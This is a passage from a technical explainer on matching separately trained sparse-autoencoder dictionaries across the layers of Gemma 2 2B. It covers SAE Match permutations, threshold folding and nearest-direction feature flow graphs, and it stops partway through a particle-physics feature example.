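# Tracking Features Across the Layers of a Language Model by Matching Separately Trained Dictionaries

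## Sparse dictionaries at each layer and the problem of linking them

A large language model computes its output in a series of layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside those layers to explain how the model arrives at its output. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites the activations at one point of the model (a vector of numbers) as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as apostrophes or legal terms. Researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, so nothing records which direction at layer 11 continues which direction at layer 10. Feature matching methods identify these links after training. Chaining the matches over many layers produces a graph of how the contents of the model change with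 depth.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The running vector is called the residual stream. It has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of the matching work.

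A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: at each position it computes a weighted combination of information from that position and earlier ones. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) applies the same small neural network to each position separately. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it,

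$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

These equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vectors entering each block (and, in Gemma 2, those leaving it). Substituting the first equation into the second shows that a layer's output is its input plus what its two blocks add. Repeating this down to the first layer shows that the stream at any depth is the initial token embedding plus everything the blocks have added up to that point.

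This additive structure is why we expect features at neighbouring layers to be related. A block cannot overwrite the stream and can remove a direction only by adding its negative. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Gemma Scope* that the output of any one block is typically a small fraction of the stream. Most of what is present after layer 10 should therefore still be there after layer 11.

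### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A space with 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more concepts than that by placing them along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The concepts interfere slightly with each other, but this does little harm as long as few of them are present on any one token. The hypothesis would also explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It is still a hypothesis, though. Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can arise for other reasons, and that the dictionary methods described next can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

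If the hypothesis is roughly right, one can try to recover the concepts by finding a large set of directions such that every activation vector is a sum of a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) did this with a one-hidden-layer network on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The resulting directions were easier to interpret than neurons or principal components, though the advantage shrank towards the final layers.

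The version that most matching studies use works as follows. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let the autoencoder have $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The encoder first computes one number per feature,

$$z = W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}},$$

and then compares each number with a learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

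This rule is the JumpReLU. With a threshold of 2, an input of 1.9 gives an activation of 0 and an input of 2.1 gives 2.1. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features,

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$, the $i$-th column of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the decoder vector of feature $i$: the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The full list of features is the dictionary. Training minimises

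$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the description sparser but less accurate. A count does not change when the weights change by a tiny amount, so its gradient is zero, and Lieberum and colleagues therefore train the thresholds with approximate gradients. Cunningham and colleagues had avoided this problem by penalising the sum of the activations instead of their number, but this also makes activations too small even where a feature is clearly present. A third design, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

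The L0 of an autoencoder is the average of $\|f(x)\|_0$ over tokens. An L0 of 60 means that the dictionary describes a typical token with 60 features out of perhaps 16,000. Lieberum and colleagues trained several autoencoders with different L0 values at each position, because no single value is correct. They also measured how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Replacing the residual stream worsened predictions consistently more than replacing the output of a single block. Matching features cannot include the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, although that part is still present in the model.

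Comparing two features requires a measure of how alike they are, and the simplest one uses their decoder vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\|d\|\,\|d'\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Most dictionaries fix every decoder vector at length 1. The cosine is then the dot product, and the squared distance between two vectors is $2 - 2\cos(d,d')$, so ranking pairs by distance or by cosine gives the same order. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.02 in absolute value, and even the best match among 16,384 random candidates would usually have a cosine below 0.1. A cosine of 0.5 between features at neighbouring layers is therefore far above what random directions would give, although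 learned directions need not be spread as evenly as random ones.

### Why separately trained dictionaries do not line up

The reconstruction is a sum, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Suppose one shuffles the features of a trained autoencoder by applying the same permutation to the rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, the entries of $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, the thresholds and the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. In matrix form, with a permutation matrix $P$, the activations become $Pf$ and the decoder becomes $W_{\mathrm{dec}}P^{\top}$, and since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity,

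$$W_{\mathrm{dec}}P^{\top}Pf = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f.$$

Reordering the features in a dictionary changes neither the reconstruction of any input nor the number of active features. Both terms of the training objective therefore stay the same, so the objective does not favor any order. The final order depends on the random starting weights and the course of training.

Cunningham and colleagues call the order of features in a dictionary arbitrary. An automatic labelling procedure described the first five features in one of their layer-1 dictionaries as concerning parts of personal names, actions, words beginning with W, the number 5 and legal terms. Feature 3 at one layer is no more related to feature 3 at the next than to any other feature there. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) checked this on Gemma 2 by comparing each feature with the one that has the same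 index at the next layer, and found high error for all the autoencoder parameters they compared. They then posed the linking problem as a search for the permutation that aligns the two lists.

A permutation would solve the problem completely only if both dictionaries contained the same features, which is unlikely. The model's representations change between layers, and even two dictionaries trained on the same layer share only some of their features if they start from different random weights. A matching method therefore has to find a feature's partner where one exists and recognize when there is none.

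### Appearing, persisting, splitting, merging and vanishing

Studies of matched features describe them with terms borrowed from life histories, each of which is shorthand for a statement about matches between two dictionaries. Let A be the dictionary at an earlier point in the model and B the dictionary at a later point. Two features count as matched if their similarity, under a measure the researcher has chosen, is above a chosen cutoff.

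| Term | Statement about matches |
|---|---|
| Persists | A feature in A has one match in B, and that feature has no other match in A |
| Appears | A feature in B has no match in A |
| Vanishes | A feature in A has no match in B |
| Splits | A feature in A matches two or more features in B |
| Merges | Two or more features in A match the same feature in B |

The word "splitting" has an older and more common meaning in this literature. It refers to a feature in a small dictionary dividing into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary for the same layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" feature that becomes one feature for investment banks and one for river banks.

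The matching method determines which of these events a study can observe. One-to-one matching gives every feature exactly one partner, so it cannot detect splits or merges, and it detects an appearance only if the researcher discards the weakest pairs. Another method matches each feature in B to the most similar feature in A, which is treated as its predecessor. This method can detect splits, because two features in B may share a predecessor, but not merges, because no feature in B can have two. Searching forwards from A to B can detect merges but not splits. If a graph contains no merges, the search direction alone may explain why.

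Whether a feature seems new at a layer also depends on which dictionaries one searches. The residual stream after layer 11 equals the stream after layer 10 plus the outputs of layer 11's attention and MLP blocks, so a feature without a counterpart in the earlier stream's dictionary may well have one in the dictionary of the attention or MLP output. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, describe such a feature as possibly "newborn". If none of the three dictionaries contains a similar decoder vector, they conclude only that cosine similarity does not easily explain the feature.

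The cutoff for accepting a match matters as much as the matching rule. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows features across training checkpoints rather than layers. It pairs features one to one by how similarly they activate on the same samples and accepts only pairs that score at least 0.5. It defines a lineage as an unbroken chain of accepted pairs, so a lineage that would continue with a score of 0.51 ends with a score of 0.49.

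A change in the dictionary can also look like a change in the model. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of dictionaries trained at the same point of the same model, so any difference between them comes from the dictionaries alone. In one idealised case, the first dictionary has one feature where the second has several, each active on its own share of the inputs, which together do what the single feature did. These parts all have the same decoder vector as the single feature, so the cosine between decoder vectors is 1. But the cosine between the single feature's activations and a part's, taken over all tokens, is only the square root of that part's share of the squared activation. This is 0.5 for four equal parts and about 0.45 for five. With five parts, a researcher who matches by activations with a cutoff of 0.5 would report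 that one feature had vanished and five had appeared, although the model had not changed.

The same paper proves that the two measures can disagree completely. Even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, two features can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together, or perpendicular decoder vectors and activations that are always proportional. Neither measure determines whether two features have the same effect on the model's output, so the paper defines a third similarity, which compares how removing each feature changes the output. If everything after the dictionary's position were linear, this causal similarity could never exceed the similarity of the activations.

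Absorption can cause the same confusion. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a general feature for words that start with S fails to activate on the token "short" because a feature specific to "short" has absorbed part of its direction. If this happens in the dictionary at layer 11 but not in the one at layer 10, the general feature seems to narrow between the two layers, even though the model may represent the first letter in the same way at both.

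### Two ways to connect the layers, and the open dictionaries

There are two broad ways to link features across layers. One is to keep the separate dictionaries and match their features after training, by comparing weights, counting how often features are active together, or fitting a map from one dictionary to the other. Following the matches from layer to layer gives a flow graph. The other way is to train a single model across layers, so that it learns the links during training. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on several layers at once, in which each feature has one activation and a separate decoder vector for every layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a set of jointly trained sparse models in which a feature read from the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Learning one dictionary for many layers predates the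 current tools. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2021 work by Yun and colleagues that applied sparse dictionary learning to all the residual stream layers of a language model simultaneously.

Training a dictionary for every layer takes a lot of compute, and most matching studies rely on two public collections. One is Gemma Scope, which Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in August 2024. It covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and three layers of the 27B model. Each layer of the two smaller models has autoencoders at three positions: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP block has added to it. The smallest dictionaries have 16,384 features, and the largest, available at selected layers, have about a million. The main release contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0.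 For the 2B model, the collection also includes one set of transcoders, which are sparse models that take the input of an MLP block and predict its output.

In *Llama Scope* (October 2024), He, Shu and colleagues trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 32-layer model. The dictionaries cover four positions per layer (residual stream, attention output, MLP output and a transcoder) at two sizes, about 32,000 and 128,000 features. The team trained with the TopK rule and then replaced it with a threshold, so that whether a feature is active no longer depends on how strongly the others activate. They also rescaled the decoder vectors to length 1. Both collections thus offer the same kinds and sizes of dictionary at every layer, which the simplest matching methods need.

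Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries cannot be matched to its residual stream dictionaries by comparing decoder vectors. The attention dictionaries are trained on the attention output before the block's last linear transformation, where the vector has 2,048 entries. Residual stream vectors have 2,304, so the cosine between the two is undefined. Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B before they could include attention in their graphs.

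Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a successor for the newer Gemma 3 models on 19 December. The accompanying *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) lists autoencoders and transcoders for every layer and sublayer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to the interpretability team's post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release also contains crosscoders and CLTs, so researchers can try both approaches to the linking problem on the same family of models without training the dictionaries themselves.

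## One-to-one matching by comparing weights

The work on linking separately trained dictionaries across layers began with SAE Match, a method that Balagansky and colleagues released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. In their conference slides, they gave two hypotheses behind the method, that most features stay the same as the residual stream passes through a layer and that the same feature has the same vector at different layers. If both held exactly, linking two layers would only require reordering the features in one dictionary to line up with those in the other. SAE Match looks for the reordering that makes the two dictionaries' weights match most closely. It needs no text, whereas a method that correlates activations has to run the language model on a large sample of text.

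### The search for a permutation

Suppose each dictionary has $F$ features, with decoder vectors $a_1,\dots,a_F$ at the earlier layer A and $b_1,\dots,b_F$ at the later layer B. A permutation $\pi$ assigns to each feature $i$ in A one feature $\pi(i)$ in B and uses every feature in B exactly once. SAE Match chooses the permutation that minimises the total squared distance

$$\sum_{i=1}^{F}\|a_i-b_{\pi(i)}\|^2 .$$

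For the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 features, the number of possible permutations has more than 60,000 digits, so nobody can try them all. Expanding the square makes the problem manageable:

$$\sum_i\|a_i\|^2+\sum_i\|b_{\pi(i)}\|^2-2\sum_i a_i\cdot b_{\pi(i)} .$$

The first sum does not involve $\pi$. The second adds the squared lengths of all the vectors in B, so it is the same for every permutation. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising the sum of the dot products. When all decoder vectors have length 1, as in Gemma Scope, each dot product is the cosine similarity of a matched pair.

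This is a linear assignment problem. The dot products form a table with a row for each feature in A and a column for each feature in B, and the task is to choose one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, so that the total is as large as possible. Subtracting a fixed amount from every entry in one column lowers the total of every permutation equally, because every permutation uses that column once, so the best permutation stays the same. An algorithm can therefore adjust the columns until the largest entries of the different rows fall in different columns. Those entries are the solution, because no permutation can have a larger total than the sum of the largest entries in each row. The best-known algorithm of this kind is the Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. The running time of its modern versions grows with the cube of the number of features. The table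 has about 268 million entries for two dictionaries of 16,384 features each, and a trillion for two dictionaries of a million features each.

A case with two features per layer shows how this differs from picking the nearest vector. Let layer A have the directions $a_1=(1,0)$ and $a_2=(0,1)$, and layer B the directions $b_1=(0.96,\,0.28)$ and $b_2=(0.8,\,0.6)$. All four have length 1. The cosines are:

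| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| $a_2$ | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Pairing the features in order gives $0.96+0.60=1.56$, and the crossed pairing gives $0.80+0.28=1.08$, so SAE Match pairs them in order. But both features in B are closest to $a_1$, since 0.96 exceeds 0.28 and 0.80 exceeds 0.60. A researcher who matched each feature in B to its closest earlier feature would conclude that $a_1$ had split in two and that nothing continued $a_2$. One-to-one matching pairs $b_2$ with $a_2$ because $a_1$ is paired with $b_1$.

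### What the method takes from aligning whole networks

The formulation comes from research on merging neural networks. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) asked whether the weights of two networks trained separately on the same kind of task can be averaged. Averaging them directly usually fails because unit 7 in one network generally does not correspond to unit 7 in the other. They reordered the second network's units to match the first's, which does not change what the second network computes, and then interpolated between the two sets of weights. For two ResNet image classifiers, the loss along the interpolation path did not rise above the loss at the endpoints.

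Ainsworth and colleagues tried two main ways of finding the order, comparing how the units respond to the same data and comparing the weights themselves. *Model Merging* (2026), a more recent account of the field, still presents the same two approaches. For activations, they could solve a separate linear assignment problem for each layer. Matching weights is harder because reordering the units of a hidden layer rearranges both the weights leading into it and the weights leading out of it, so the choice at one layer affects the best choice at the next. They proved that with more than two layers of weights the joint problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm probably does not exist. Instead, they fixed all the permutations but one, solved for that one as an ordinary assignment problem, and cycled through the layers until nothing improved. In their experiments, matching by weights did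 about as well as matching by activations and was orders of magnitude faster.

SAE Match avoids the hard version of this problem because it only has to reorder the columns of the decoder matrix, one per feature. The rows correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which are the same at every layer because each block adds its output to the same vector. Matching two layers is therefore a single assignment problem, which can be solved exactly.

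Matches between dictionaries are also harder to check than matches between networks that are being merged. Two networks trained for the same task are likely to contain similar units, and one can test a match by merging the networks and measuring the loss. Two dictionaries at different layers describe different activations. A best permutation always exists, but it may pair features that don't belong together.

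Balagansky and colleagues mainly matched features by comparing their decoder vectors, encoder rows and encoder biases together. For layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, they also tried matching on the decoder or the encoder alone, and compared the schemes by how often matched features were active together. The decoder alone did about as well as all the weights combined, but the encoder alone did poorly. The researchers left the reason for later work. One plausible explanation is that an encoder row has to separate its feature from all the others that overlap with it, so it depends on the rest of the dictionary as well as on the direction it detects. Lieberum and colleagues start each encoder in Gemma Scope as a copy of the decoder, but the two can diverge during training.

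### Folding the threshold into the weights

The squared distance between decoder vectors of length 1 ignores the JumpReLU thresholds. Balagansky and colleagues proposed a way to include them, which they call parameter folding. Consider one feature with encoder row $e$, bias $\beta$, threshold $\theta$ and decoder vector $d$. When its input $z=e\cdot x+\beta$ exceeds $\theta$, the feature adds $z\,d$ to the reconstruction. Since $\theta$ is positive, the condition $z>\theta$ is the same as $z/\theta>1$, and

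$$z\,d=\frac{z}{\theta}\,(\theta d).$$

So one can replace the parameters by

$$e'=\frac{e}{\theta},\qquad \beta'=\frac{\beta}{\theta},\qquad d'=\theta d,\qquad \theta'=1,$$

and the feature will be active on exactly the same tokens and contribute exactly the same vector. With a threshold of 2 and an input of 2.1, the original feature adds $2.1\,d$. The folded one has an activation of 1.05 and a decoder vector of $2d$, which again gives $2.1\,d$.

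Any sparse autoencoder can be rescaled in this way without changing its output. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes this as a nuisance in training, because an autoencoder can shrink its activations, and any penalty on their size, by scaling the encoder down and the decoder up. The usual remedy is to fix every decoder vector at length 1. Folding instead picks the equivalent version in which every threshold is 1. The length of a folded decoder vector is then the old threshold, which is the smallest contribution the feature makes when it is active. This length does not measure how strongly the feature is typically active, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

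Balagansky and colleagues use folding because the norm of the residual stream and the average threshold both increase with depth in Gemma 2 2B. They argue that without folding, matched features have decoder vectors of the same length but activations on different scales, and that folding moves this difference into the decoder, where the comparison can account for it.

The algebra of the assignment problem gives a narrower account of what folding does. With folded vectors, the squared lengths are $(\theta^A_i)^2$ and $(\theta^B_j)^2$. A permutation still includes each of them exactly once, so their total is constant, as before. What remains to maximise is

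$$\sum_i \theta^A_i\,\theta^B_{\pi(i)}\,\cos\!\left(a_i,b_{\pi(i)}\right).$$

Folding therefore affects the decoder assignment only by weighting each cosine by the product of the two features' thresholds. If all features in A share one threshold and all features in B share another, every cosine gets the same weight and the best permutation is the same as without folding.

Lieberum and colleagues train each Gemma Scope autoencoder on activations divided by a constant, chosen so that their mean squared norm is 1, and afterwards multiply all the thresholds in that dictionary by the same constant. Growth of the residual stream from layer to layer therefore scales all the thresholds in a layer equally, so it cannot affect which features the decoder assignment pairs. Only differences between thresholds within a layer can change the pairing. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes the standard treatment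 of BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens during training and then receive a single global threshold for use afterwards. Because all their features share that threshold, folding leaves their decoder assignment unchanged.

However, a common factor can change the result when the comparison also includes the encoder, because it multiplies the decoder part of the score and divides the encoder part. With thresholds well above 1, the decoder part dominates, which would fit the finding that matching on the decoder alone works about as well as matching on everything.

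### How folding can reverse a match

The two-feature example shows how strong the reweighting can be. Let the thresholds be 1 for $a_1$, 6 for $a_2$, 5 for $b_1$, and 1 for $b_2$.

| Pair | Cosine | Product of thresholds | Folded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, $b_1$ | 0.96 | 5 | 4.8 |
| $a_1$, $b_2$ | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8 |
| $a_2$, $b_1$ | 0.28 | 30 | 8.4 |
| $a_2$, $b_2$ | 0.60 | 6 | 3.6 |

Pairing in order now scores $4.8+3.6=8.4$ and the crossed pairing scores $0.8+8.4=9.2$, so folding has reversed the assignment. Both rows have their largest entry in the column of $b_1$, so an algorithm has to lower that column to give the rows different matches. Subtracting 4.4 from it leaves 0.4 against 0.8 in the first row and 4.0 against 3.6 in the second, so $a_1$ goes to $b_2$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$.

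The new partners $a_2$ and $b_1$ are 74 degrees apart. They end up together because both have large thresholds, as the squared distance between two folded vectors makes clear:

$$\|\theta a-\varphi b\|^2=(\theta-\varphi)^2+2\,\theta\varphi\,(1-\cos(a,b)).$$

The first term penalises a difference between the thresholds $\theta$ and $\varphi$, and the second penalises the angle between the two vectors. In the example, pairing $a_2$ with $b_2$ matches a vector of length 6 with one of length 1, so their squared distance is at least 25 whatever their directions.

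It is reasonable to give priority to features that contribute long vectors if the aim is to replace one layer's reconstruction with another's, because errors on those features do more damage. If the aim is to find which feature continues which concept, there is little reason to give up a cosine of 0.96 for one of 0.28. The thresholds here are deliberately extreme, and how often folding changes a match in a real dictionary depends on how widely its thresholds vary.

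The formula also implies that when two directions are equally far apart at two pairs of layers, the squared distance is larger where the thresholds are larger. Balagansky and colleagues found that the distribution of distances differs between pairs of layers for this reason, so a cutoff chosen at layers 10 and 11 does not work for layers 20 and 21.

To test folding, they computed matches with and without it and measured the error of both on the folded weights. The folded matches had the lower error, but their error could not have been higher, because the folded assignment is by construction the permutation with the smallest total error on folded weights. A fair comparison needs a criterion that was not used in the matching.

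### Judging matches by their descriptions

Balagansky and colleagues used written descriptions of the features as such a criterion. They matched Gemma Scope residual stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 features. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public dictionaries, has a short description of each feature, written by GPT-4o. A language model then compared the descriptions of two matched features and labelled them "SAME", "MAYBE" or "DIFFERENT". The team first used GPT-4o for this too, then switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini after finding little difference in the results. Each experiment followed 100 features over 16 layers, for about 1,600 judgments.

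The judge gave folded matches better verdicts than unfolded ones, which is better evidence for folding than the error on folded weights. The verdicts also agreed with the distances. Balagansky and colleagues sorted the matches between layers 19 and 20 by squared distance and found that pairs with small distances had similar meanings, while features with large distances had no similar counterpart. At three pairs of layers, the pairs labelled "SAME" had smaller distances than the others. This agreement supports the basic idea of the method, since the matching did not use the descriptions. It also means that a match's distance helps indicate how good the match is.

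The judge gave almost no "SAME" verdicts before layer 10, after which their number began to rise. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the early dictionaries they used, which differ widely in L0 from one layer to the next. They also suggest that features in the first layers may respond to several unrelated things, which makes them difficult to describe in a phrase. They do not conclude that the early layers rebuild their features from scratch while the later ones mostly pass them on. Matched features were active together less often in the early layers, but still some of the time, so some of these matches link related features even where the judge found no resemblance.

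The scale is more lenient than its labels suggest. The judge's instructions define the top score as two explanations being "about the same things". Their example pairs "words related to data labeling and classification" with a description of labels or identifiers in a structured format. A person might call these features related but not the same. Each layer contributes only about 100 pairs out of some 16,000, so small differences between neighbouring layers could be due to chance.

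Descriptions are only a few words long, so different features can easily receive similar ones. If a dictionary has dozens of features for numbers, pairing any of them with any number feature at the next layer could produce a "SAME". One vague or mistaken description is also enough to turn a correct match into a "DIFFERENT". Lieberum and colleagues list the robustness of claims about what features mean among the open problems for Gemma Scope. Because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and a model from the same family compared them, both steps may also make the same kinds of mistakes.

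Even perfect descriptions would show only that two features concern the same subject, not that the earlier feature caused the later one to activate. The model might compute the same concept afresh at layer 11 from something else in the residual stream, and the descriptions would still agree. Testing for causation requires an intervention, such as removing the earlier feature and observing the later one.

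### Composing permutations over many layers

To follow a feature over more than one layer, one can chain the matches. If $P^{A\to B}$ and $P^{B\to C}$ are the permutation matrices for two successive steps, their product gives a link from A to C:

$$P^{A\to C}\approx P^{B\to C}\,P^{A\to B}.$$

The alternative is to solve the assignment problem for A and C directly. Chaining takes less computation, since the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B require only 25 assignment problems, compared with 325 for matching every pair of layers. It also gives a path through every intermediate layer, which a direct match skips.

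Chained matching and direct matching can disagree even when every step in the chain is correct. Suppose each layer has three directions in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, and each layer turns all of them by 40 degrees. Matching one layer to the next pairs every direction with its own rotated version, at a cosine of 0.77. After two steps the directions have turned by 80 degrees, so the chained match has a cosine of only 0.17. Matching the first layer directly to the third instead pairs each direction with the rotated version of a different one, which is 40 degrees away and has a cosine of 0.77. Neither method is right in every case. If a concept changes gradually, the chain may be the better record of its history, even though its two ends no longer look alike.

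Balagansky and colleagues treat the direct permutation as exact and the composed permutation as an approximation that should get worse with distance. To test this, they matched layers 10, 12 and 20 to every later layer in both ways. They scored the verdicts as 1 for "DIFFERENT", 2 for "MAYBE" and 3 for "SAME" and averaged them. With direct matching, similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. The composed permutations worked adequately over short distances, especially in the later layers, but then diverged from the direct ones.

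The figure of five layers is rough. Gemma 2 2B's last layer is number 25, so features that start at layer 20 have only five layers left and cannot show whether features typically last longer than that. The estimate has to come from the features that start at layers 10 and 12. The average score is also hard to interpret. An average of 2 could mean that all pairs are doubtful, or that half are the same and half unrelated. Interpreting it requires the average for randomly paired features at the same layers, because a lenient judge will give some of those pairs a 2 or a 3.

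Still, this decline would be expected if each step has some chance of going wrong. If 90% of features kept their meaning at each step, and losses were permanent and independent, 59% would retain their original meaning after five steps and 35% after ten. Drifting directions and mistaken matches would both produce such a curve, and the judge cannot distinguish between them.

### What a permutation cannot express

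A permutation matches every feature at one layer to exactly one feature at the next. Chaining permutations therefore links every feature at layer 10 to a feature at the last layer, whether or not any of the original meaning survives, and every feature at layer 25 to a feature at layer 0. Permutations alone can't show that a feature has appeared or disappeared between layers.

Discarding the weakest pairs allows some features to be counted as appearing or vanishing, but each discarded pair leaves one feature unmatched in each layer. If the dictionaries are the same size, the number of features counted as vanishing therefore always equals the number counted as appearing, whatever the model does. These matches cannot show that some layers mostly create features while others mostly remove them.

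One-to-one matching still cannot represent a feature that splits, and splitting also leads to errors elsewhere in the results. Suppose layer A has one feature for legal terms and one for apostrophes, while layer B has two features for legal terms and none for apostrophes. The assignment can match the legal feature in layer A to only one of the two in layer B, so it must pair the other with the apostrophe feature. After discarding weak pairs, a researcher would record that one feature persisted, one vanished and one appeared. The apostrophe feature did vanish, but the feature recorded as new came from the split of the legal feature.

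In a full dictionary the effect can spread. The solution maximises a total over all features, so a feature without a good partner can take another feature's second-best partner, leaving that feature with its third-best. A change elsewhere in the dictionary can therefore break a good match. Allowing features to remain unmatched at a fixed penalty would limit this, and standard assignment algorithms can handle it. The penalty would act as a cutoff that someone would have to choose. The matching would still be unable to represent features that split or merge.

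Balagansky and colleagues write in their conclusion that they chose one-to-one matching as a first step, that some features evidently do not match this way, and that more sophisticated methods are worth exploring. Two of them, Balagansky and Gavrilov, later worked with Laptev and others on a method that drops the one-to-one restriction.

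## Flow graphs built from the nearest decoder direction

Laptev and colleagues released their method in February 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, that July. For each feature in one dictionary, it finds the feature in another dictionary whose decoder vector points in the most similar direction. Several features can share the same match, so the matching need not be a permutation. SAE Match compares only residual stream dictionaries, but this method also includes dictionaries of the attention and MLP outputs, so it can suggest which part of a layer a feature came from.

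### Three scores for each feature

Take a feature from the dictionary for the residual stream after layer $L$, with a decoder vector $f$ of length 1. The method computes

$$s^{(P)}=\max_k\; f\cdot d_k^{(P)},\qquad P\in\{R,M,A\},$$

where $d_k^{(P)}$ are the decoder vectors of the dictionary at position $P$. $R$ stands for the residual stream after layer $L-1$, and $M$ and $A$ stand for the MLP and attention outputs of layer $L$. All the vectors have length 1, so each score is a cosine. The feature that achieves the maximum is the predecessor at that position. Laptev and colleagues interpret the scores in combination:

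| Score for the previous residual stream | Scores for the MLP and attention outputs | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over: the feature already existed and passed through the layer |
| High | At least one high | Processed: a block changed an existing feature |
| Low | At least one high | Newborn: a block may have created the feature |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained by cosine similarity |

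The boundary between high and low scores varies from layer to layer, and the researchers give no general rule for setting it. In some of their experiments, they cut a graph wherever the residual score fell below 0.5 and dropped MLP and attention features scoring below 0.15. The 0.15 cutoff is lenient, because random directions can score nearly that high.

The scores make sense only if all the dictionaries share one activation space, meaning that each coordinate stands for the same thing in every vector. The MLP and attention outputs meet this condition because the model adds them to the residual stream. Having the same number of entries is not enough, since a cosine between vectors from two unrelated models of the same width would be meaningless. The vectors in Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries have a different number of entries, so the team used its own attention dictionaries.

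### Searching backward and chaining the links

The search runs backward from a later feature to earlier ones to find where the feature came from. A forward search shows where a feature goes, but it is less useful for finding new features, because a feature that first appears at layer 11 has no match at layer 10 to start from.

In the two-feature example from the previous section, the backward search gives $b_1$ and $b_2$ the same predecessor, $a_1$, so it records the split that the permutation does not show. The search also chooses each link independently, so a poor match elsewhere in the dictionary cannot affect a good one.

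Laptev and colleagues also define a more general version, which keeps several predecessors:

$$T^{(A\to B)}=\mathbb{1}_{x>0}\!\left(\mathrm{top}_k\!\left(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(A)\top}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(B)}\right)\right).$$

The matrix product contains the cosine of every pair of features. The top-$k$ operation keeps the $k$ largest values for each feature being matched and sets the rest to zero, and the indicator function turns the remaining positive values into ones. With $k=1$ this is the nearest-direction rule. With $k=2$ each feature can have two predecessors, so the graph can show merges as well as splits. But $k=2$ would also link $b_1$ to $a_2$ at a cosine of 0.28, so a cutoff matters more when $k$ is larger. The team mostly uses $k=1$.

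The researchers follow a feature over many layers by matching neighbouring layers and chaining the links, because meanings change too much between distant layers for direct matching. They extend the chain backward and forward from the starting feature. With $k=1$, the flow graph is a single line of residual stream features, with MLP and attention features attached at the layers where their scores pass the cutoff. There is always a nearest direction, so the line reaches back to layer 0 unless a cutoff stops it.

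### A particle-physics feature and its history

The main example starts from 24/res/14548, which is feature 14548 in the residual stream dictionary after layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. Its description on Neuronpedia mentions particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. The table shows part of the feature's graph, with shortened descriptions.

| Feature | Subject of its description |
|---|---|
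| 0/res/14403 | Neglect or care in family relationships |
| 2/res/12939 | Numerical data from surveys and observations |
| 4/res/11935 | Particle physics |
| 6/res/2452 | Detection of dark matter |
| 7/mlp/6110 | Datasets and classification in statistics or machine learning |
| 7/res/16335 | Measurements in particle physics |
| 11/res/7614 | Particle physics, especially W and Z bosons |
| 16/res/10649 | Particle physics experiments |
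| 17/mlp/8454 | Theoretical physics and gauge theories |
| 17/res/8130 | Gauge bosons |
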